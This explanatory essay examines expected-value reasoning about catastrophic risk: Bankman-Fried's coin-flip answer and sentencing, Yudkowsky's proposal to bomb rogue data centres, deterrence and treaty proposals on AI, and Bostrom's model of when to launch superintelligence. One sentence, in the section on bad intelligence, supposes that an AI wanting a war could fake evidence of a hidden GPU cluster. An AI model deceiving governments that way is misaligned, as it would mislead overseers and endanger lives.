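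Economists often assume that the value of money is logarithmic, so that each doubling adds the same amount. Applied to Earths, this means refusing the game if there is any chance of losing, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and no prize can compensate. Taken literally, the logarithmic function can't rank policies, since every policy carries some risk of extinction and so scores minus infinity. Adding 1 to the number of Earths before taking the logarithm fixes this. One Earth is then worth 0.69 and the gamble 0.51 × 1.10 = 0.56, so the player still refuses.

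A bounded value function, which limits how good things can get, guarantees that the player eventually stops, but not that he stops in time. Suppose value rises in proportion to the number of Earths up to 1,000 and then stays flat. The player accepts nine rounds and stops at 512 Earths, because the next round would be worth only 0.51 × 1,000 = 510. The chance that anybody survives all nine rounds is 0.23 per cent. To refuse the first round, he needs a function that also flattens early.

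Someone with a person-affecting view can reject the bet without assuming that additional lives have diminishing value. The people on the second Earth don't exist yet, so on that view creating them doesn't count as a benefit that could offset the 49 per cent chance of killing everybody.

Bankman-Fried chose the linear function because he thought good deeds, unlike personal wealth, don't lose their value as they pile up. In April 2022, on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation for effective altruists, he said that "more good is more good". The host, Rob Wiblin, said that gambling $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for an individual but "not so crazy" for an altruist, and Bankman-Fried completely agreed.

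Constantin replied that even donations have diminishing returns, since the best projects get money first. Bankman-Fried's own foundation spread its grants over many small organisations, which makes sense only if giving the hundredth million to the same organisation would do less good. Wiblin's example of a donor also differs from Cowen's bet on the whole world. A donor can reasonably be nearly risk-neutral because he is small compared with the world's problems and other donors will carry on if he goes broke, but no one would be left to carry on if the world were lost.

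Bankman-Fried had made a similar argument about money in a Twitter thread in 2020. He imagined a bettor with $100,000 and a 10 per cent chance of winning 10,000 times the stake. The Kelly criterion, a formula for choosing the size of repeated bets so that wealth grows fastest in the long run, recommends a stake of about $10,000. He would bet more like $50,000, he wrote, because his own value function was "closer to linear". Constantin accused him of not knowing where the formula came from. But he had specified a single bet, and he warned that anyone who kept staking much more than $10,000 would probably go broke, so he seems to have understood the danger of repetition. (For Cowen's coin, the Kelly stake would be 2 per cent of the Earth.)

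### From the witness box to the sentence

At Bankman-Fried's trial in October 2023, the prosecution's main witness on this subject was Caroline Ellison, his former girlfriend, who had run Alameda. According to a court reporter's notes, she testified that he had told her in private that large coin flips were fine if they had positive expected value, even if the world was at stake. Cowen reposted the notes in *Blast from the past, SBF edition* (2023) on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, and linked to his interview with Bankman-Fried for context.

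Reports differed on the terms of the bet. According to The Block's *Inside the trial*, Ellison said that heads must make the world "more than twice as good". In Weiss (2023), a report for Fortune, the condition was "twice as good", and FXStreet (2023) called Bankman-Fried "the man who'd flip a coin". Blockworks' *SBF’s ambitions went too far, judge says when handing down 25-year sentence* reported that Judge Lewis Kaplan, at the sentencing on 28 March 2024, described him as "willing to flip a coin as to the continued existence of life" and civilisation on Earth, if the chances of avoiding catastrophe were "imperceptibly greater".

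| Version | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowen's question | 51% | Two Earths | 1.02 |
| Ellison, as The Block reported her | Even | A world more than twice as good | More than 1 |
| Ellison, as Weiss reported her | Even | A world twice as good | 1 |
| Kaplan's sentence | Barely better than even | None mentioned | Barely more than 0.5 |

Even the most reckless utilitarian would turn down the bet in the last row, because the best he could do is keep what he already has. Kaplan did know that the prize was a doubled world, since he had cited Ellison's testimony describing it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The tiny edge in the odds sounds more like Cowen's game than Ellison's coin, but the reports name only her testimony as his source.

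The defence had raised expected value too, as a reason for mercy. Bankman-Fried's lawyer, Marc Mukasey, called him an "awkward math nerd" who thinks in probabilities about everything, and said he made decisions out of maths, not malice. The prosecutor Nicolas Roos answered that if Bankman-Fried "thought the mathematics would justify it, he would do it again", according to Molly White's *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried*. Kahneman made nearly the same argument to Crockett about why she couldn't trust a consequentialist. Kaplan seems to have agreed with Roos. He said expected value could just as easily be called cost-benefit analysis, and that Bankman-Fried's way of thinking was "a leitmotif" of his judgement of the case, according to Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024). He also thought Bankman-Fried had weighed the cost of getting caught, "discounted by probability or improbability", as The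 Nation's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Hallucinations of Grandeur* quotes him.

Nobody can say how many years the coin-flip remark added to Bankman-Fried's sentence. Kaplan calculated an offence level of 60 under the sentencing guidelines, based on the money lost, the victims, the perjury and similar matters. The scale stops at 43, which corresponds to life in prison. The prosecution wanted 40 to 50 years and the defence 6.5, and Kaplan imposed 25. The remark could have affected only how far below the guidelines he went. Bankman-Fried's appeal, which he lost in 2026, was about other issues, such as whether FTX had been solvent.

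Cowen commented on the judge's words only in the headline of a Marginal Revolution post, *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, which quoted Kaplan's remark and the passage from the interview. Read as advice, the headline is about announcing the maximising, not doing it. But the judge relied on a private conversation that a colleague repeated under oath, so Bankman-Fried would have faced the same testimony even if he had never gone on a podcast. The interview mostly gave journalists and bloggers a recording of him saying the same thing himself.

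### Was it a stripped quotation?

Kaplan's sentence left out the prize. People usually quote the interview with its caveats, and Constantin and Cowen both reprinted the whole exchange. Neither the prize nor the caveats help Bankman-Fried much. In the full version he still accepts a 49 per cent chance that everyone dies, and the objections to that don't depend on misunderstanding the prize. He had also said that he felt strongly about the principle behind his answer, so he can't claim he was only playing along.

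Some effective altruists still defend the bet. They say that "twice as good" has to mean doubling everything of value, including the entire future, which is far more than the second population that most of us picture. They may be right about the size of the prize, but that has no bearing on who is entitled to accept the bet on behalf of everyone else.

### Did the answer predict the fraud?

Constantin thought FTX undeniably followed its founder's views on risk, for instance by borrowing against its own token, which could ruin the company if the price fell. According to Michigan Public (2023), Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried would risk losing $10 million on a coin flip for a chance of winning more than that, and that he ran his businesses in the same spirit. In late 2021 she warned him about taking out $3 billion in loans to invest in start-ups, but he went ahead.

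Bankman-Fried's willingness to take the bet explains his recklessness but not his dishonesty. Ellison also testified that he thought rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" had no place in his version of utilitarianism (Fortune, 2023). That belief explains the false balance sheets much better than his attitude to risk does. A risk-neutral person who kept those rules would not have taken the deposits, though a cautious person who felt free to steal might have.

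The game and the fraud do share one feature, a bet made without the consent of the people who bear the risk. Cowen's player stakes the lives of eight billion people, and Bankman-Fried staked his customers' deposits. In the interview, Bankman-Fried raised a caveat about universes but did not mention consent. That omission is a weak warning sign, because Cowen had asked what a Benthamite should do. For a Benthamite, consent matters only through its effects, and many philosophy students would also have left it out.

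Bankman-Fried's answer would have been weak evidence of fraud even if fraudsters were more likely to give it. Suppose that one founder in a thousand commits a major fraud, and that such people are five times as likely as honest founders to accept Cowen's bet. Then about one in 200 of the founders who accept it is a fraudster. These figures are invented, but fraudsters would have to be far more likely than honest founders to accept the bet before accepting it justified suspecting anyone. The pandemic research on utilitarian beliefs found no link to rule-following, so it gives no reason to think they are. People who saw a confession in the interview after November 2022 already knew that FTX had collapsed.

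Kaplan's position was different because he had to predict the behaviour of a convicted man who had lied in the witness box and tried to influence a witness. Given that record, the coin remark is reasonable supporting evidence, but it fits awkwardly with another of Kaplan's findings. According to Fortune (2024), he rejected the claim that Bankman-Fried had meant to act altruistically and said that Bankman-Fried wanted political influence. If so, Bankman-Fried's willingness to gamble for a better world was partly a pose, and the judge could treat the remark as evidence of an appetite for risk but not of a sincere moral theory.

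### Objections before the collapse

Some effective altruists had publicly rejected this kind of thinking while Bankman-Fried was still a billionaire. On 2 September, in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) wrote that the movement's core ideas were a constant temptation to cause trouble, and that its members needed to temper them with pluralism and moderation. He thought they mostly did, but he was less reassuring after the collapse. Later that September, David Manheim (2022) went further in *"Doing Good Best" isn't the EA ideal*. He denied that effective altruism requires maximising, certainly in the naive sense, and said that a maximising attitude was already doing substantial damage in the movement.

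Both objected to maximisation in general, not to double-or-nothing bets in particular. On such bets, Constantin noted that people had been writing for years about the diminishing returns of large donations. These doubts were on record, as were Beckstead's about fanaticism, but so was Wiblin's remark about the $10 billion. A listener in the spring of 2022 could reasonably have thought that risk-neutral giving was a respectable position in the movement.

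The public now knows the idea mainly from Bankman-Fried, its worst advocate. *The Altruists*, a Netflix drama released in November 2026, includes the line "Going all in every time is the mathematically optimal strategy", according to The Ringer. The same week, Bankman-Fried gave an interview from prison to a 14-year-old podcaster, who asked him whether he would flip a 51/49 coin for his own freedom. In *Sam Bankman-Fried Says AI Has 25% Chance of Ending Humanity*, Dellinger (2026) reported that Bankman-Fried put his p(doom) "somewhere in the 25% range" and still thought FTX would have been worth it, fraud aside, because of the good its foundation did. Dellinger ended by suggesting it was time to ask the effective altruists in the AI industry what they would be willing to sacrifice for the greater good.

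## Eliezer Yudkowsky's airstrike passage in TIME

Eliezer Yudkowsky had answered a version of Dellinger's question, unprompted, in March 2023. He works outside the AI industry, at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and has warned for more than twenty years that an AI much smarter than people would probably kill them. In a TIME article, he set out what governments should be prepared to risk to stop anyone from building one.

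Yudkowsky was responding to an open letter that asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. He thought a six-month pause was better than none but didn't sign because the letter asked for far too little. He wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. He gave no percentage but called this "the obvious thing that would happen", rather than a remote chance.

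Yudkowsky proposed an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the long computations that produce new models, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down large clusters of GPUs, the chips used for training, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. Two sentences made the article notorious. In the first, he wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In the second, he wrote that diplomats should make it explicit that preventing extinction by AI was "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that allied nuclear countries would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large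 training runs less likely.

### The strike as an inequality

Yudkowsky wrote no formula, but his two sentences imply that a strike is worth making if the extinction risk it removes outweighs the risk of nuclear war it adds. Here a is the extinction risk removed and w is the risk of nuclear war added, both in percentage points. Counting only people now alive, extinction would kill all 8.2 billion. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, a hostile report on the article, predicted that a full nuclear exchange between the United States and China would kill billions, so this calculation assumes that a nuclear war would kill half of humanity.

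a × 8.2 billion > w × 4.1 billion

w < 2a

The strike passes the expected-value test if it adds less than two percentage points of nuclear risk for every percentage point of extinction risk it removes. The amount of extinction risk removed depends on a person's p(doom) and on how much of the danger would be removed by destroying one data centre.

| p(doom) | Share of the danger the strike removes | Extinction risk removed (a) | Largest acceptable rise in the risk of nuclear war |
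|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | All | 99 points | Any |
| 99% | A tenth | 9.9 points | 19.8 points |
| 5% | All | 5 points | 10 points |
| 5% | A tenth | 0.5 points | 1 point |

Someone who puts the danger from AI at 5 per cent could still support some strikes. Israel bombed nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and neither attack led to a general war. If a strike on a country without nuclear weapons carried a similarly small risk and removed a tenth of the danger from AI, it would pass the expected-value test even at 5 per cent. The two people would disagree about striking a nuclear power. If bombing a data centre in Russia carried a 15 per cent chance of nuclear war, the person at 5 per cent would refuse even if the strike were certain to end all danger from AI, while the person at 99 per cent would go ahead to remove a tenth of it.

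The formula understates how ready the person at 99 per cent should be to risk nuclear war, because it counts as losses the war deaths of people he expects AI to kill anyway. By his estimate, the expected number of survivors is 82 million if nobody acts, and 4.1 billion after a nuclear war that kills half of humanity and ends AI development.

Counting future people, as Bostrom does, also raises the limit. A nuclear war from which people recovered would hardly matter compared with extinction, so nearly all the expected harm of nuclear war would come from the chance that civilisation never recovered. If that chance were 1 per cent, the limit would rise from 2a to 100a. The person who puts the danger from AI at 5 per cent would then accept a 50-point rise in the risk of nuclear war to remove a tenth of that danger, which is close to how Häggström's president reasons about Germany.

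### What the headlines kept

VICE's headline compared nuclear war with "developing advanced AI", whereas Yudkowsky had compared it with extinction. His comparison was a tragic trade-off because lives were at stake on both sides. Someone who read only the headline would take it for a taboo trade-off, and a monstrous one, between mass death and a technology. The headline's ranking of outcomes is still roughly what he believes, since a nuclear war leaves survivors and he expects a superhuman AI to leave none.

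The report under the headline quoted both sentences in full, so VICE's readers could check them. But it also said that he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke" countries that kept researching AI. He had not written that, and misreporting him is worse than quoting him without context. VICE also assumed that the United States and China were the countries most likely to bomb each other's data centres, though he wanted both to be in the agreement.

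Futurism quoted the sentence about the airstrike without the one about nuclear risk, and summarized Yudkowsky's position as shutting AI down "by any means necessary". Business Insider led with his call to "shut it all down". Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* quoted his prediction at length and mentioned his proposed worldwide moratorium.

The question raised at the White House was also about the prediction. At the press briefing on 30 March, according to the White House (2023) transcript, Peter Doocy of Fox News told the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that an expert thought "literally everyone on Earth will die" without an indefinite pause, and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. Reporters laughed, and so did she. "It sounds crazy," Doocy went on. "But is it?" She replied that the administration had a comprehensive process in place.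 Journalists covered the exchange as comedy. Mediaite titled its article *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling*, and Asher (2023) is titled *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*.

Doocy had left out "the most likely result", but including it would not have helped much, because Yudkowsky wrote flatly elsewhere in the article that everyone would die if people went ahead. The ridicule at the White House was about his forecast, which involved no trade-off. The outrage elsewhere was about the harm he would accept to prevent that outcome. Anyone who attributes both reactions to explicit reasoning will overstate the public reaction it provokes, since a speaker who does no calculation can still be laughed at for predicting the end of the world.

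Nobody seems to have surveyed readers about the passage. One effective altruist sent the article to four friends outside the movement and reported their reactions. One friend thought it made sense to slow AI down drastically, given what the experts feared. Another agreed that safeguards were needed but found the article overwrought. Four people are too few to draw much of a conclusion about a national magazine's readers, and these four read the whole article rather than just a headline.

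### His clarification

Some self-described libertarians quoted the passage as a call for violence. Yudkowsky answered them on Twitter the day after the article came out. He wrote that politics rests on force and that writers ought to admit it. He took this view partly from George Orwell, who had shown how euphemisms hide the harm done by brutal policies, and partly from the novelist Robert Heinlein, who thought citizens should not feel superior to the police who defend their laws. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who proposes a law accepts that people who defy it will go to jail, and that guards may shoot them if they try to escape. Likewise, anyone who proposes an effective treaty accepts that enforcing it may take sanctions that starve families, or a war. He thought it made little moral difference if the threat worked and nobody had to carry it out.

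Yudkowsky distinguished lawful from unlawful force. He granted that lawful force isn't always right and that one could make a case for John Brown, the American abolitionist who took up arms against slavery, but he still thought the distinction mattered. He disagreed with local rules that block new housing, for instance, but didn't endorse shooting the city councillor who enforces them. People who call a treaty "violence" blur that distinction, he wrote, and may encourage terrorism.

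A day later he corrected the misreading that he had suggested nuclear strikes on countries that refuse to sign. He meant that if such a country was building a data centre that might kill everyone, the allies should be willing to destroy the data centre first, with conventional weapons, even if the country had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. The risk of nuclear exchange he had mentioned was the risk that the other side would retaliate. He saw no reason to abandon the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. His example was a coalition of Britain, the United States and China facing a Russia determined to build. He wanted the allies to declare their intentions well in advance, because he believed both world wars began when countries had been unclear about what would make them fight.

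His explanation fits what he had written, because running a risk of nuclear exchange isn't the same as proposing to start one. He was less fair to his readers when he suggested that only people who had been lied to could misread the sentence, because he hadn't said who would fire the missiles, and the sentence came soon after one about bombing other countries.

Many of Yudkowsky's defenders call the proposal treaty enforcement, but that is also slightly generous, because the country under attack would never have signed the treaty. Yudkowsky conceded this, writing that most international agreements bind only the states that join them and that an alliance that threatened outsiders would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 strike on Osirak, Iraq's unfinished reactor, as a precedent. He expected everyone to die, and he did not expect anyone to adopt the plan, which described what he thought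 it would take to prevent that.

### Objections to what he meant

Several effective altruists understood all this and still thought the plan was a terrible idea. One of them granted that it might make sense for someone as sure of doom as Yudkowsky, but argued that the threats would fail anyway. In the critic's example, Xi Jinping decides that AI is about to kill everyone and threatens to bomb Silicon Valley's data centres unless the United States dismantles OpenAI within six months. The critic put the chance of American compliance below 1 per cent. Giving in would invite another ultimatum, so the United States would more likely speed up its research and hide its data centres. China would then have to back down or attack.

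If this objection is right, *a* in the inequality is zero or negative, and no p(doom) is high enough to justify the risk. The objection is therefore more damaging than the complaint that Yudkowsky is too pessimistic. He could answer that one country's ultimatum is a poor model for a joint warning from several great powers, which a holdout would find much harder to ignore. But a holdout that has nuclear weapons and doubts the coalition would act may still treat the threat as a bluff and defy it.

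The same critic noticed that p(doom) depends on how the world behaves. Governments frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would also be willing to spend trillions on making AI safe, and to cut a holdout off from chips, trade and the internet. The danger in that world would be lower than in ours, so a strike would reduce it by less, and using today's p(doom) to calculate the strike's value would be a mistake. Yudkowsky's own figure would presumably fall less than most people's, because he thinks the technical problem may take decades.

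Another difficulty is bad intelligence. A hostile government or an AI that wanted a war could fake evidence of a hidden cluster, much as false reports of weapons of mass destruction helped start the Iraq war. If half of the suspect data centres turned out to be harmless, the expected value of a would halve, while w would stay the same.

The moral objection does not depend on numbers. Suppose that Uganda, which has signed no treaty, trains an AI to look for a cure for a disease that afflicts its people. Outsiders order it to stop and bomb it when it refuses. As with Cowen's game, the people harmed have not agreed to the bet, though here those who drop the bombs believe that Uganda is gambling with everybody's lives. Another critic attacked the precedent of Israel's strike on Osirak. The strike was illegal under international law and no treaty authorised it, so it is an awkward example for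 Yudkowsky, whose defence is that the force he proposes would be lawful.

### The same threat in the language of deterrence

Two years later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) discussed attacks on data centres at length. Its writers had much better connections than Yudkowsky. Hendrycks was the director of the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Wang the head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that any state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

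In their account, states would escalate in steps, starting with espionage, then covertly sabotaging training runs, then openly attacking a data centre's cooling or power supply with cyberweapons. If these failed, "some leaders may contemplate" physical attacks on data centres, though the three thought such attacks were probably unnecessary. The last step was "broader hostilities", including threats to targets unrelated to AI. The three appealed to Herman Kahn's example of "thinking about the unthinkable" and recalled that Bertrand Russell, later a critic of nuclear strategy, had once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

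Hendrycks's group agreed with Yudkowsky on the essential point that states will break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. Yet the published replies were mostly about whether the standoff would be stable. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and his colleagues made physical attacks a last resort, but deterrence would rest on missiles alone if projects became hard to sabotage by stealth. MIRI's own researchers, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), worried that the threat of sabotage works only while each country can see what the others are building.

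In online discussion of the paper, people in AI policy compared the two cases. One, who knew Washington well, was puzzled that anyone considered it a gaffe to mention force, and wrote that the gaffe in Washington would be to call something a major threat to national security and rule out military action. Another had heard colleagues call Yudkowsky's remark one of the worst things anyone had done for AI policy, citing as evidence that people had mocked it on Twitter. These are recollections of private conversations, so they show that some specialists thought badly of the passage, but not that it reduced their influence.

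Strategists' vocabulary alone may not explain the difference in reception, because the proposals differed in other ways too. Yudkowsky wanted a halt that looked permanent and told governments what to do. Hendrycks and his colleagues said their standoff already existed by default, though they also advised states to prepare better cyberattacks and build data centres far from cities. They offered several steps short of bombing, while Yudkowsky's article went from tracking chips to airstrikes with nothing in between. Their argument also works for a government whose p(doom) is 1 per cent, because a rival that keeps control of its superintelligence is a threat as well. Averting that threat adds a second benefit to the left side of the inequality, one that anyone who fears Chinese or American domination can accept without believing that AI will cause extinction.

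Hendrycks and his colleagues were vaguer than Yudkowsky, who had named the risk of nuclear war explicitly. To see what their phrase "broader hostilities" might involve, a reader has to know that the existing ladders of escalation between nuclear powers end in nuclear war.

### The book and the draft treaty

Yudkowsky held to his position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025 and written with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, who argues that people with grave fears about AI should state them plainly. Reason's hostile review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, quoted the book's proposal that an international coalition destroy rogue data centres with "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes", even at the risk of nuclear war, because "data centers can kill more people than nuclear weapons".

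The wording is harder to misrepresent than it was in 2023. The word "conventional" rules out VICE's reading, cyberattacks and sabotage give governments alternatives to bombing, and the reason for using force appears alongside the proposal to use it. In TIME, the claim that everyone would die came many paragraphs before the airstrike passage, so a journalist could easily quote the passage without it. Even the magazine Reason, which thought the danger imaginary, reprinted the justification along with the threat.

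More sympathetic reviewers disagreed about whether this was enough. UnHerd (2025) noted that the plan meant bombing the data centres of countries that broke the treaty, but did not think this an overreaction if one accepted the premise. Transformer's *Book Review* complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had described their policies in "the most shocking way possible", since threats of force stand behind all international agreements anyway. If so, they could have left the threat unstated without losing anything. Yudkowsky had argued in 2023 that an unstated threat deters nobody.

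"Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?", an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, repeats the position. It says that if a country pressed ahead despite international pressure, the signatories might have to use military force, and that saving humanity would justify even a war. It cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons, so that strike gives little idea of what would happen if the target did. The supplement also concedes that a government might gamble if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Yudkowsky and his co-author, Nate Soares, think those odds are badly wrong and that leaders who understood the danger would not want to cheat. The scheme therefore depends on most of the major powers moving from roughly the bottom rows of the table towards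 the top ones.

Four of their colleagues at MIRI wrote the threat into a draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Article XII lets any party take "Protective Actions" when it has credible evidence that someone, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence. These include sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. Sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council come first, except in emergencies. The attacking state must explain publicly what it has targeted and what would make it stop, and the treaty's council reviews the action afterwards.

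Scher and his colleagues noted that similar agreements often leave such threats implicit. They spelled theirs out because they thought deterrence needed clarity and explicit rules would make abuse easier to prevent. They also argued from a lower probability of extinction than Yudkowsky's, writing that even a 10 per cent chance is unacceptable and that many experts think the chance is about that high. This argument appeals to readers who find Yudkowsky's certainty absurd, but it also makes the inequality harder to satisfy. At 10 per cent, a strike that removes a tenth of the danger satisfies it only if the strike adds less than two percentage points of nuclear risk.

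| | Who would strike | What comes before a strike | Risk of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, 2023 | Allied states | Multinational agreements | Accepts "some risk" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Any threatened rival | Espionage, sabotage, cyberattacks | "Broader hostilities" |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | An international coalition | International pressure | Accepted |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Any party to the treaty | Sanctions, visa bans, the Security Council | Absent from Article XII |

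The draft treaty is far more precise than the TIME article about who may attack, when and under what rules, but Article XII contains no counterpart to the article's sentence about nuclear exchange. Scher and his colleagues acknowledged only that such actions are "escalatory". The parties promise not to retaliate against each other for measured strikes, but that promise does not cover a nuclear power that never joined. The omission may reflect the style of treaties, which don't usually estimate the odds of disaster. The book, published two months earlier, still included the nuclear risk, so MIRI as a whole had not stopped mentioning it.

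### Data centres as targets in 2026

In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. In *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, Balents (2026) called this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history. Iran was already at war with the United States and Israel, so the attack can't show how likely a peacetime strike would be to start a war.

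In August the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former government adviser. CNAS (2026) presented it as a study of how human-level AI might shape competition with China. According to a Taiwanese news report, 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), Stokes recommended exercises to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from reaching human-level AI first. He discussed options from diplomacy to physical strikes, and admitted that strikes could lead to all-out war. The analyst William Hartung called the idea extremely reckless. Hu Xijin, a former editor of China's Global Times, wrote that Beijing should treat any such attack as a declaration of war and strike back at the American mainland.

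Retellings soon dropped the conditions, as they had in 2023. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) presented an option to examine as a proposal. This happened even though the writer had a conventional career in national security and used the approved vocabulary.

Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reminded readers that in 2023 Yudkowsky had wanted countries to be ready to bomb a "rogue" data centre. Wilkins was right that Stokes wasn't the first to suggest such strikes, but the two men want opposite things. Stokes is asking how the United States could keep China from winning a race, while Yudkowsky wrote, in the paragraph that made him notorious, that anyone who talks of arms races is a fool.

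## Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence

Yudkowsky was willing to risk a nuclear war to stop anyone from building a superhuman AI. Nick Bostrom, whose work on existential risk influenced many of the same people, has since published calculations that favour building one. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) answered the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book by saying that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day, and he thought a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compared launching one to risky surgery for a fatal condition and rejected the common comparison with Russian roulette.

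In Bostrom's simplest model, launching superintelligence immediately raises people's life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent. This startled readers who knew him for counting 10¹⁶ future lives. The difference arises mainly because this paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the years of life that people now alive would lose to extinction. He also set aside what he called "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation, and left the calculation that includes future generations for later work.

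### Where the 97 per cent comes from

Bostrom assumed that people have 40 years left on average. He got this by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. For life after a successful launch, he used the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 per cent a year. If that rate never rose with age, people would live for another 1 ÷ 0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if:

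(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 0.97

If launching carries a 97 per cent risk of immediate death, each person has a 3 per cent chance of about 1,400 years of life. The expected value is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, two more than without launching. This bet has the same structure as the one Bankman-Fried accepted.

The highest tolerable chance of extinction depends heavily on how much life the AI adds. If it added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left, the limit would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good. Bostrom thought a misaligned superintelligence, one with aims its makers didn't intend, might not kill everybody, so the tolerable chance of building one could be higher still.

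### What the other assumptions do

The simple model offers a choice between now and never. In the next one, people can wait while researchers make the AI safer, but some of them die in the meantime. Call the annual death rate m₀ before launch (1/40) and m₁ afterwards (1/1,400). If safety work cuts the risk by a fixed fraction g each year, then r = −ln(1 − g), and the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

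p* = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

If safety work cuts the remaining extinction risk by 10 per cent a year (g), the risk at which it becomes better to launch than to wait (p*) is about 19 per cent. Someone who starts with a 20 per cent risk should wait eight months, and someone who starts at 18 per cent should launch immediately. At p*, another year of safety work would remove about two percentage points of extinction risk, but the average person would lose about as much from the chance of dying before the launch.

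The wait before launch is longest when safety work makes slow but steady progress. If progress is very fast, researchers soon finish the work, and if there is hardly any, waiting gains little.

Bostrom then added three more assumptions, one at a time. The first is a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, which makes a year of life a decade from now count about three quarters as much as one today. The second is that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now. The third is that extra years have diminishing value, so that doubling someone's discounted, quality-adjusted years makes them only about 1.67 times as valuable. He took this from health economists' estimates of how people value longer lives.

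The delays in the table are Bostrom's. The second column follows from his formulas and gives the highest risk worth accepting if the choice is between launching now and never launching.

| Assumptions so far | Limit, now or never | Start at 20%, falling 10% a year | Start at 50%, falling 10% a year | Start at 80%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
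| Plus 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
| Plus life twice as good | 72% | No delay | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| Plus diminishing value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

The paper's third model applies an ordinary discount rate, which cuts the 97 per cent figure by more than half. Discounting shrinks the 1,400 years expected from a successful launch to the equivalent of about 33, and the 40 years expected from the alternative to about 18, so a successful launch no longer looks 35 times as good. Quoting 97 per cent as the paper's conclusion therefore ignores this model.

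The figure is less extreme in context, but under the later models launching is still acceptable at risks that most people would find appalling. With all the assumptions in the last row, the risk at launch is 18 per cent in the first case, 21 per cent in the second and 58 per cent in the third.

The paper's treatment of death rates deserves more attention than the 97 per cent figure. A constant rate of 1 in 40 a year gives the right average lifespan, but it implies about 205 million deaths a year, while the paper's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million. Most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now, so the model makes a short delay look more than three times as deadly as it is. With the actual rate in the formula, and safety improving by 10 per cent a year, the highest risk at which people should launch immediately falls from 19 per cent to about 6.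 The death rate would rise as today's population aged, but people facing a 20 per cent risk at the start would still wait several years instead of eight months.

Bostrom argued, without putting figures on it, that giving extra weight to the interests of the worse off favours an earlier launch, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose from a gamble and less time to wait for better odds. He considered an objection he called the "full cup", that nobody gains much from living beyond about seventy. This would favour a later launch, because the old would have little to gain and the young would have their normal span to lose. He rejected it, arguing partly that people who dislike the idea of a very long old age are picturing frailty and loneliness, which he assumed the AI would cure. He also cited a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up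 at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The most elaborate models separate the time it takes to develop a highly capable AI from any pause before releasing it widely. Bostrom thought safety work would go much faster once researchers had the real system to study. In one scenario, the system exists today, and safety work cuts the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for 0.3 years, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for five years, and 2 per cent after that. The recommended pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5 per cent, 1.3 years if it starts at 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 per cent or more.

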